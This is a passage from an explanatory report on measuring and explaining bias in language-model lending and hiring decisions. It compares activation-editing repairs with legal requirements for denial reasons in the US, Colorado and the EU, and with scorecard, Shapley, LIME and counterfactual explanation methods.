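| Mistral Small 24B | 39.7% | 32.9% | −0.10 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 79.6% | 79.3% | −0.48 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 83.1% | 86.7% | −1.11 points |
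| Gemma-3 12B | 53.5% | 67.0% | −3.71 points |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the correction of bias, but this is hard to accept for Gemma-3 12B, which Tripathy and Buckmann also studied. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising the lower group's rate to match the higher group's would add only 6 points to the average, and closing an equally large gender gap in the same way would add about 6 more. The average rose by 13.5 points, so the edit probably changed something besides race and gender. In the simple setting, where there was little bias to correct, no model's rate moved by more than 1.8 points.

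In exploratory work, they also found that models tended to be more biased in realistic settings when more of their most influential SAE features were related to race or gender. They had too few models, and too many ways to run the analysis, to draw firm conclusions. The mortgage study found no race features, but this result suggests that studies of other tasks might.

No independent replication of the edit appears to exist as of December 2026, but later studies support parts of the finding about outcomes. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. Among OpenAI's models, the gap was 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023, 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and undetectable in 2026. The models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or showed no gender gap. The 2024 models are therefore biased in the same direction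 that Karvonen and Marks found, but the gaps are much smaller, and newer models may not have them.

### Why a successful repair is weaker evidence than a measured cause

Even if deleting a race direction closes a racial gap, the direction may not have caused the gap. An edit can make outcomes equal in many ways, including some that have nothing to do with race.

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B to decide on university applicants whose names suggested their race. Using distributed alignment search, they found a 500-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional activation at the last token. Copying the subspace's contents from one applicant to another gave the same decision as changing the name in up to 85% of test cases. They then tried to remove the bias, which they measured on a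 scale from 0 to 50 by how much decisions on identical qualifications varied between four racial groups.

| Edit | Bias score | Black applicants accepted | White applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 49.75% | 62.00% |
| Replace the race subspace with its average | 5.75 | 62.75% | 57.50% |
| Delete the race subspace | 2.60 | 63.75% | 62.25% |
| Delete a random subspace of the same size | 0.00 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

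Deleting a random subspace gave a perfect bias score because the model then rejected everyone. Deleting the race subspace had the same result on a hiring task. Averaging the race subspace instead was safer on that task and reduced the bias score from 8.55 to 5.31.

The edits also transferred poorly to other prompts and tasks. When Nguyen and Tan presented the university applications as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, averaging the same subspace reduced the bias score, but acceptance rates fell from around 40% to 5% or less. Using the university subspace on the hiring task reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, and acceptance rates stayed high. But deleting a random subspace reduced the score to 3.95, also with high acceptance rates, so much of the improvement may have had little to do with race.

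Karvonen and Marks's edit is more convincing because it used only two directions at each layer, those directions came from a different set of prompts, and the edited models still accepted some candidates and rejected others. The directions therefore probably carry information about race and gender that matters to the decision, but this evidence doesn't show how much of the original gap passed through them.

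A repair can even succeed by offsetting a bias that comes from somewhere else in the model. Suppose a hiring model ignores gender but gives 2 extra points to anyone who attended a women's college. If half of the female candidates went to one, women score on average 1 point more than equally qualified men. An edit that takes 1 point from every woman closes the average gap, although gender never affected the score. It also penalises the women who went to other colleges.

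Changing the input measures a cause more directly than changing the model's internals. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all of them favoured women. Telling the models to ignore gender didn't help, but removing the name eliminated nearly all the advantage. This identifies the name as the source of the bias without assuming which internal direction represents gender.

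Researchers could measure the internal cause with the paired résumés that Karvonen and Marks already have. They could copy only the values along the race and gender directions from Tamika Williams's run into Todd Baker's, and then do the reverse. Because these values would come from real inputs, the change would be of a size that occurs naturally in the model. If copying them reproduced most of the difference in the margin, and copying values along random directions did not, the race and gender directions would account for most of the gap between those two decisions. If it reproduced only a small part of the difference, the bias would have to act mainly through something else in the model, even though the repair had worked.

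## What must lenders and other regulated deciders explain?

In the United States, a lender that rejects Todd Baker's mortgage application has to tell him why, even if nobody fully understands the model behind the decision. An employer that rejects his résumé generally doesn't have to give a reason. Congress added the lender's duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The details are in Regulation B, a federal rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers.

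### What counts as a principal reason

After an adverse action, such as denying a loan or refusing to raise a credit limit, a lender must give the applicant its reasons in writing or tell them how to get those reasons. It normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to do this. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, the statement of reasons must be specific and indicate the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

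Section 1002.9 doesn't define "principal reason", but the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, narrows the meaning:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- A lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The CFPB's example is the age of a car.
- No set number of reasons is necessary, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
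- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

The stated reason must be faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, and not merely plausible. Under a similar warning attached to Regulation B's sample forms, a lender that ticks the closest reason on the form has not complied if the model used a different one.

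Lenders also have to disclose much less than many researchers expect from an explanation. Two lenders whose models use debt in different ways could both send a notice that simply lists "amount of debt". These notices are partly meant to help people improve their credit or correct a mistake. An applicant who learns only that "length of residence" was a factor can check the lender's records, but can't tell how many more years would be enough.

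For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either that of applicants who only just passed or that of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. A principal reason is therefore roughly a factor on which the applicant lost unusually many points compared with some group. The commentary doesn't require that removing it would have led to approval. An applicant far below the threshold may have four principal reasons, even if improving any one of them alone wouldn't change the decision. So a lender must still give reasons when either of two problems would have been enough for denial.

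The commentary also covers preemption, though not under that name. Suppose a lender scores each application by computer, and a loan officer reviews only those that pass. If an applicant fails the scoring, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes but the officer denies the application, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. Similarly, under Halpern's definition of cause, when the model denies an applicant with a short credit history without ever running its debt check, the short history is a reason for the denial and the debt is not.

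It is less clear how the rules apply to a language model instructed to act as an underwriter. Regulation B treats any system that isn't a statistically sound scoring system as "judgmental", a category that probably includes such a model. But the commentary on judgmental systems refers to the factors that the person making the decision reviewed, and there may be no such person when a model makes the decision.

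The word "considered" is also hard to apply to a language model, which in one sense considers everything in its prompt. Probing research has shown that a model can represent information that has little effect on its output. "Principal reason" must therefore mean more than that the information was present, but the commentary contains no test for how much a factor must matter inside such a model.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a second, different list when a lender uses a credit score and bases a denial even partly on a consumer report. The lender must disclose the score, its date, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered the score. The list is limited to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

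Key factors explain the score, which may have had little effect on the denial. For example, high card balances could lower an applicant's score, while the lender turned down the loan because it was too large for the applicant's income. The CFPB therefore does not accept a list of key factors in place of the principal reasons.

### Complex models after the withdrawal of federal guidance

For three years, the federal position was that a lender could not use a complex algorithm if this prevented it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. The CFPB set out this position in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03. Under the circular, a lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own model.

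In a footnote to the circular, the CFPB said that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders were expected to be able to validate the approximation. It added that this might not be possible for models that are harder to interpret.

The CFPB withdrew Circular 2022-03 on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed on its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The others included a 2023 circular on the sample forms and a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. All of these were interpretations of existing law, so the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B and the official commentary remain in force. Most of the reasoning in Circular 2022-03 was quoted from those texts, and a court could still reach the same conclusion from them.

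Lenders no longer have the one federal document that directly addressed the accuracy of explanation methods. The reasons they give must still be accurate, but neither the regulation nor the commentary sets out how to check this for a neural network. A lender would have no official standard to meet, whether it relied on ablation or steering or asked the model to write its own reasons.

### Whether a protected trait caused the decision

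Giving accurate reasons and not discriminating are separate duties. A lender that treats everyone equally still fails to give accurate reasons if its notices are vague. Listing "county" as a reason may be accurate, but the lender may still be discriminating if it chose county as a stand-in for race.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination on grounds including race, sex, age and marital status. For decades, regulators recognised two ways to break this rule. Disparate treatment means treating applicants differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group, unless the policy serves a legitimate business need that the lender can't reasonably meet in a less harmful way.

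On 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026, but left the duty to give reasons unchanged. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes the changes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it works as a proxy for a protected trait and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or harm people on that basis. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington to set the rule aside, but not to suspend it in the meantime.

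Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. Some state laws go further. New Jersey's 2025 regulations, for example, apply disparate-impact standards to automated lending decisions, according to National Mortgage Professional.

A claimant can show disparate impact mainly from outcomes, such as approval rates by race, without looking inside the model. Causal tests can contribute more to claims of disparate treatment, which concern why a decision was made. But a direction associated with race forms during training without anyone designing it, so a test showing that the model penalised Black applicants along this direction would not by itself show that anyone at the lender intended it. A lender that saw the result and kept using the model would presumably find it harder to deny intent.

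Courts often ask whether the protected trait was a but-for cause of the decision. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employment case, the Supreme Court said the test requires courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It gave the example of two employees, a man and a woman, who are both attracted to men and are otherwise alike in every relevant way. If the employer fires only the man for that attraction, his sex is a but-for cause of the firing.

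This resembles a removal test, with the other sex as the reference value. It is closest to changing the name on an application, as Tripathy and Buckmann did. Courts can't rerun a human decision, so they have to infer whether it would have changed from the treatment of similar people, documents and testimony. A lender can rerun a model, but someone still has to decide what stays the same when race changes. Changing only the name would leave any mention of a historically Black college on the application, and the model could respond to that instead.

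A factor can be a but-for cause of a decision without being a principal reason for it. Suppose a model starts every applicant at 3 points, subtracts a penalty for debt, subtracts 1 more point from Black applicants, and approves anyone whose final score is at least 0.

| Black applicant | Debt penalty | Score | Score without the race penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 (deny) | 0 (approve) |
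| Second | 6 | −4 (deny) | −3 (deny) |

Race is a but-for cause of the first denial, although debt lowered that applicant's score by three times as many points. The Court in *Bostock* accepted that an event often has several but-for causes, so an employer can't escape liability by pointing to another contributing factor. The second applicant also lost one point because of race but would have been denied anyway, so under a strict but-for test that denial was not discriminatory.

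Congress addressed cases like the second one in employment law in 1991. An employee can now establish a violation of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and reinstatement, but it has still broken the law. A but-for claim about a model's decision requires the decision to reverse, but a change in the margin would still be relevant to whether a trait was a motivating factor.

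Other laws set a stricter standard for causation. The Supreme Court requires but-for causation for age discrimination claims in employment and for race discrimination claims under the Civil Rights Act of 1866, which covers contracts, including loans. It has not decided which standard applies to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

In *Safeco Insurance Co. v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court had to choose a reference value. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to send a notice when it charges a new customer more based on a credit report, and the Court read "based on" as requiring but-for causation. One side wanted to compare the customer's rate with the best rate available, which would have required notices to nearly everyone without an excellent score. The Court instead chose the rate the insurer would have offered without considering the credit score. GEICO, one of the insurers,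 had calculated a rate from a neutral score, which matched the rate it offered the customer, so it owed him no notice. It would have owed him one if the Court had chosen the best rate as the comparison.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Federal agencies also supervise how banks manage the models they use, but their recent guidance sets few expectations for explanations. On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in replacing their main 2011 guidance. The new guidance covers conventional statistical scoring models. The OCC's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative and agentic AI because these technologies are new and changing quickly, so a language model that answers A or B to a mortgage application falls outside the guidance. The guidance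 is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which introduced a framework for OCC examiners. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework focuses on generative and agentic systems and covers many uses, including credit decisions.

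The OCC's supervisory framework sets no new requirements. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, and examiners should not treat these systems as a separate category of risk. The OCC wants banks to match the intensity of their controls to how much harm a failure could do, not to how sophisticated the technology is.

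The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) describes an illustrative risk score that includes explanation as one of several factors. This factor is whether someone can trace an output to a rationale sufficient for legal duties such as adverse action notices. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

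Tracing a decision to a rationale is a weak safeguard if the model wrote the rationale, as Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests showed. An examiner would have to ask how the bank knows that the rationale describes how the model made the decision.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. It argues that the OCC ignores the risk that models will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and leaves banks to judge how AI affects fair lending (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It also objects that the framework omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. In an earlier report, the group called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of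 lending models.

The demand for a guaranteed explanation overlaps with existing law, since Regulation B already requires reasons for credit denials and the OCC's framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged. Audits would add more, because an applicant who receives a notice has no practical way to test whether the reasons are accurate, and neither the April guidance nor the November framework requires a bank to let an independent party test them.

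### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado has gone further than the federal government. Its 2024 AI law would have required companies to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before that law took effect, the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, replacing it with a less demanding one. From 1 January 2027, the new law applies to decisions in which automated technology materially influences someone's access to credit, employment, insurance, housing, education, healthcare or essential government services.

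According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a company must notify people beforehand that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a trained human reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the system and must not defer to its output.

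The required description mostly covers how the company used the system. A lender could explain that a model recommended denial and a loan officer confirmed it, without identifying what in the application led to the recommendation. An applicant may learn more by using the right to correct data. If the lender corrects a wrong income figure and runs the model again, the result shows whether the error changed the recommendation. However, the law requires human review, not a second run, and it doesn't let people correct the model's scores or predictions.

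Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. According to the National Law Review, lenders can use the notices they already send under the two federal credit laws if those notices also include what Colorado requires. A company that refuses human review on the grounds that it would not be commercially reasonable must support that claim with specific evidence.

Nobody knows when Colorado will be able to enforce its new law. xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the two sides agreed to an order that a federal judge issued on 27 April 2026. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains that xAI has until 28 days after the final adoption of the rules, including rules for a replacement law, to ask for an injunction. The attorney general can't begin enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on that request. Companies must still comply from 1 January. Penalties under the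 new law are up to $20,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can enforce it, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it.

The attorney general has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce replied that such a promise is not binding. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties.

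### The right to an explanation in the European Union

European law comes closer to requiring the result of a causal test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

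In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The Court held that she had a right to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them.

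The Court suggested that it could be enough for the company to tell the person how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual about the input, much like editing one line of a loan application and running the model again. A European lender might have to say that the model would have approved the loan at an income of €45,000, whereas an American lender could give only "income" as the reason. The Court offered this form of explanation as an example, so others may also be acceptable, and it did not say which changes a company should report when several would reverse the decision.

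Companies often argue that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A bank that rents a model from another company may be unable to supply much, since editing activations requires access to the model's internals.

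Article 86 of the EU's AI Act separately gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on a high-risk system's output and significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers credit scoring and, unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, does not require the decision to be solely automated. No court has yet said how "main elements" compares with the similar-sounding "principal reasons".

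In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the EU postponed that classification too. Lawyers can therefore reasonably disagree about whether a rejected borrower can already use Article 86.

EU countries have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess creditworthiness, the applicant can ask for human intervention, which includes a clear explanation of the assessment, the logic and risks of the automated processing, and its effect on the decision. The applicant can also express a view and ask for a review. A lender that rejects an applicant must tell them about the automated processing and their right to a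 human assessment.

The directive does not cover mortgages, so it would not apply to the loan denial used as an example here. Under the older Mortgage Credit Directive, the lender only has to tell the applicant about the rejection without delay, mention any automated processing behind it, and disclose the result of a database search if the rejection was based on it. A mortgage applicant who wants to know more has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

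### Employment, insurance and public benefits

Several of these duties extend beyond lending:

| Law | Employment | Insurance | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | No | No | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | If the employer relied on a consumer report | If the insurer relied on one | Some licences and benefits |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Yes | Essential government services |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions |
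| AI Act, Article 86 | Including hiring, promotion and dismissal | Life and health insurance | Essential benefits and services |
| Consumer Credit Directive | No | No | No |

A rejected job candidate in the United States usually learns the employer's reasons only by suing. Under *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), if the candidate presents enough initial evidence of discrimination, the employer must state a legitimate reason for the rejection. The candidate can then try to show that this reason is a pretext. If a model screened the résumés, the dispute would partly be about whether the stated reason is faithful to how the model decided or only plausible. Running the same résumé through the model again under another name would provide relevant evidence.

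The Constitution gives people who receive public benefits stronger protection, whatever technology an agency uses. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice of its reasons, and a chance to contest them at a hearing, before it stops their payments. An agency that stopped someone's benefits because of a model's output would have to give reasons specific enough for that person to contest, and a risk score alone would hardly meet that standard.

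## Would internal interventions give better reasons than the methods lenders use?

Lenders already have several ways to choose the reasons for a denial, all of which use the entries on the application or in the credit file. Internal interventions take more effort, so they are worth using only if they find reasons that these methods miss or show that a reason these methods give is wrong.

### Scorecards and their averages

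A scorecard gives an applicant points for each factor, and the lender approves anyone whose total reaches a minimum. The two methods in the CFPB's commentary rank the factors by how far the applicant's points fall below the average for that factor, taken either among applicants who barely passed or among all applicants.

Take an applicant with 45 points on a scorecard that requires 80:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
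|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| Credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 28 | 18 |
| Debt | 15 | 35 | 20 | 24 | 9 |

Debt ranks first under one method and last under the other, and a lender could send either list of reasons. People who just passed tend to have modest incomes and little debt, so this applicant differs from them mainly in debt. Applicants in general have higher incomes and more debt, so this applicant differs from them mainly in income.

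Each shortfall is also the number of points the applicant would gain if we replaced their points for that factor with the average. The scorecard methods are therefore a kind of mean ablation, carried out on an application entry instead of an internal feature. Accepted practice already depends on a reference value, and choosing a different one can change the main reason.

A principal reason still does not necessarily decide the outcome. Raising this applicant's debt points to the average for applicants who just passed would bring the total only to 65.

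Some denials need no ranking. If a lender automatically rejects anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the commentary requires it to name the bankruptcy. This requirement can be harder to apply with a language model, because a lender that puts such a rule in the instructions can't be sure whether the model followed it or weighed the bankruptcy against everything else.

The two scorecard methods date from 1982. The CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, a blog post that is now archived, acknowledged that how they apply to AI models may be uncertain, and listed the accuracy of explanation methods for deep learning as a subject to explore. The commentary allows other methods that give similar results, but the two scorecard methods disagree so much here that a wide range of results could count as similar. It is unclear what "similar" would mean for a neural network, which has no table of points to compare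 against.

### Shapley values

On a scorecard, high debt lowers the score by the same number of points whatever else is in the file. A machine-learning model might penalise debt much more heavily when the applicant also has a short credit history. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the score among factors that interact like this.

The version most relevant to denials starts from a reference applicant who passed. We switch the factors one at a time to the rejected applicant's values and record how much each switch changes the score. We then repeat this for every possible order and average the results. For n factors, the value for factor j is

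φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of factors that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of factors in the group. The score is v(S) when the factors in S have the rejected applicant's values and all others have the reference applicant's.

Here is a model with two factors that denies anyone who scores below 0:

| Credit history | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
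| Long | Low (the reference applicant) | 4 |
| Short | Low | 3 |
| Long | High | 2 |
| Short | High (the rejected applicant) | −3 |

If we switch the history first, the score drops by 1 point. If we switch it after the debt, the score drops by 5. The Shapley value of the history is the average, a loss of 3. Switching the debt lowers the score by 2 points if it goes first and 6 if it goes second, so its value is a loss of 4. Together the two values account for the full difference of 7 points, and debt ranks first.

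With two factors, each Shapley value is the average of an installation effect and a removal effect. Giving the approved applicant a short history lowers the score by 1 point, and giving the rejected applicant a long one raises it by 5, so the Shapley value for history is 3 points. Averaging makes the values for the two factors add up to the difference between the applicants' scores, but 3 points is not the effect of either change. A rejected applicant who reads that a short history lowered the score by 3 points could reasonably conclude that a long one would raise it to 0, when it would in fact raise it to 2.

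If the factors don't interact, the order makes no difference and each Shapley value equals the shortfall on that factor. So when the model is a scorecard, Shapley values that compare the applicant with those who barely passed give the same result as the first scorecard method.

The number of combinations doubles with each added factor. Six factors need 64 runs of the model for each reference applicant, and 20 need more than a million, so common software such as SHAP approximates the values. SHAP often starts from an average prediction instead of a particular applicant. In a credit example in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), the average score for "good credit" was 0.7 and the rejected applicant's was 0.32. The values accounted for the 0.38 difference, although the model would have declined anyone below 0.5. Like those from the second scorecard method, they are reasons why the applicant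 scored below average rather than why the applicant was declined.

### Local surrogates and counterfactual explanations

A local surrogate is a simple model that approximates a complicated one for applications similar to a particular applicant's. The best-known method, LIME, creates many variations on the application, runs the original model on them, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a straight-line formula. Variations closest to the real application count most in the fit. The weights in the formula serve as the explanation.

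The researcher decides how close is close enough. Suppose a model takes 2 points off for every percentage point by which debt exceeds 40% of income, and the applicant is at 44%. A line fitted to applications at 42%, 44% and 46% has the correct slope, −2. A line fitted to applications at 24%, 44% and 64% has a slope of −1.2, because debt has no effect below 40%. The second line makes debt look much less important for this applicant than it is.

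A counterfactual explanation names a change, preferably a small one, that would have led to approval. It is easier to check than explanations from the other methods, because anyone who can run the model can test the change. But it doesn't show which reasons mattered most. An applicant just below the minimum score might get approval by asking for a slightly smaller loan, even if a poor credit history lost them far more points. There can also be more than one such change. In the two-factor model, either a longer history or a lower debt would have been enough.

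Some changes are also impossible in practice. Nobody can shorten their credit history, and someone who pays off a credit card with a personal loan changes two entries, whose effects may cancel out.

### How accurate are these methods?

The most thorough public test on lending models is more than three years old. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with the research group FinRegLab to evaluate commercial and open-source tools for explaining a model's decisions. They used American credit bureau records and a random sample of 3,000 applicants whom a model would have rejected for a credit card because it estimated their risk of default at above 10%. Each tool had to name four factors behind each rejection. The models ranged from a simple regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

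They tested the four factors in two ways. First, they looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on all four. If the model accepted those people, something else must have mattered. Second, they improved the four factors and measured how much the predicted risk fell, compared with improving four random factors or four closely correlated ones.

The best tools did well on both tests, while some did no better than random choice. All the best ones used SHAP and picked the factors that had raised the predicted risk most. Tools that used LIME struggled with complex models. So did tools that picked the largest SHAP values whether they raised or lowered the risk, because this method can list an applicant's greatest strength as a reason for denial.

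The best tools also mostly agreed with each other once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. But improving only the four named factors was often not enough to reverse a complex model's denial. Blattner and Spiess also asked companies to find changes that each applicant could realistically make to get approved within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often didn't lead to approval unless they were numerous or impractically large.

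The test with similar applicants is rather lenient. People who match on four factors usually resemble each other in other ways too, so a tool could pass by naming a factor that is only correlated with the one the model uses. The second test is closer to a causal test, and its effects were smaller. Nobody knew the true reasons for the rejections, so the study could only show that some tools were better than others or better than chance. It also did not cover the final step, in which a lender translates a model's inputs into the wording of a notice.

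In a simulation, the true formula for default risk is known. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated borrowers using such a formula, then trained a credit model on their records. They calculated Shapley values for 400 rejected applicants in each of five runs. With the same reference applicants, the trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason 93.2% of the time. Models trained with two other software libraries agreed with the original model at least 94% of the time.

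The choice of reference mattered much more. At first, Sudjianto and Burakov compared each rejected applicant with a random sample of people who had just passed. When they used the most similar of those people instead, the leading reason changed for 32% of applicants. One applicant had a recent, seriously late payment and was using 53% of their available credit. These were the contributions to the gap in risk, in log odds:

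| Reference applicants | Late payments | Use of credit | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of those who just passed | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
| The most similar of those who just passed | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

Everyone in the second group had paid late at some point, so late payments distinguished this applicant less. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large, but the 32% figure covers all the rejected applicants. Both lists describe the same decision by the same model, and both would fit the commentary's phrase "at or slightly above" the minimum.

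The same applicant shows how little the name of a factor can tell someone. In the comparison with the random sample, the age of the credit file contributed the second most to the gap. The applicant's oldest account was over 24 years old, and the file counted against them for being too old, because the simulation deliberately made new files less risky for people who use a lot of their credit. A notice listing only "length of credit history" would be accurate, but nearly anyone who read it would assume the history was too short.

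### When tests of faithfulness disagree

Even with a fixed reference, researchers can disagree about which reasons are most faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They then examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing denial reasons with Shapley values.

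In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and use of credit, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the use of credit would remove all 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had the wrong figure for the use of credit, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

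The same numbers show how the tests come apart. One common test removes the named factors and measures how much the score changes, and another keeps only the named factors and measures how much of the score is left:

| Reasons named | Log odds removed with them | Log odds left with only them |
|---|---|---|
| Short history and late payments | 7 | 3 |
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The first pair does better on the removal test, which identifies necessary causes, and the second does better on the other test, which identifies sufficient ones. The choice of test therefore affects which reasons a lender puts in a letter.

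Shanklin and colleagues don't recommend switching to removal effects, which give no credit to either of two factors when each alone is enough to cause the penalty. They think the purpose of the notice should guide the choice. An applicant wants to know why they were rejected instead of approved, which favours comparing them with someone close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published example used a much stronger applicant for the comparison. How to treat interactions remains open, because the right treatment depends on whether the goal is to help people find errors or to divide responsibility among factors.

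### How internal interventions compare

The table sets these methods beside the internal ones:

| Method | What changes | About one applicant? | Ranks factors? | Is the label verified? | Do results repeat? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard shortfall | Points for an entry | Yes | Yes | Yes, the entry is known | Yes, with the same average | The table of points |
| Shapley values | Application entries | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the entry or group | Mostly, with the same reference | Ability to run the model |
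| Local surrogate | Application entries | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the entry | Depends on the variations chosen | Ability to run the model |
| Counterfactual | Application entries | Yes | No | Yes, for the entry | Several answers may be valid | Ability to run the model |
| Ablation | An internal feature | Yes, if run on that application | Yes, but backups can hide a factor | No, it needs a separate test | Depends on the reference value, token and feature dictionary | The model's internals |
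| Concept erasure | All linear traces of a concept | Possible, but most tests report averages | Poorly, since concepts differ in how much the edit removes | Partly, through the labelled examples | Depends on the method and the data | Internals and labelled examples |
| Steering | A direction in the activations | Yes, but it shows what could change the decision | No, since strengths are hard to compare | No, it needs a separate test | Depends on strength and layer | The model's internals |

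The biggest difference is in how reliable the labels are. A lender that changes the income line knows what it changed, though it may still misunderstand how the model used that line. Someone who changes a feature labelled "low income" inside the model can't be as sure, because the label may not match what the feature represents.

Current methods also have a problem with labels, though a smaller one. Sudjianto and Burakov had to treat the credit limit, the balance and the share of credit used as a single group, because any two of them determine the third. Their method could show that the group counted against someone, but not which of the three to name. The mortgage form in Tripathy and Buckmann's study has a similar problem, because changing either the loan amount or the loan-to-value ratio alone changes the implied value of the house.

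What counts as the same test is also less settled for internal methods. With Shapley values, the main choice is the reference applicant. An ablation requires that choice and also the choice of layer, token and feature dictionary. Noël's results suggest that the token alone can matter more than the feature.

### What internal tests could add

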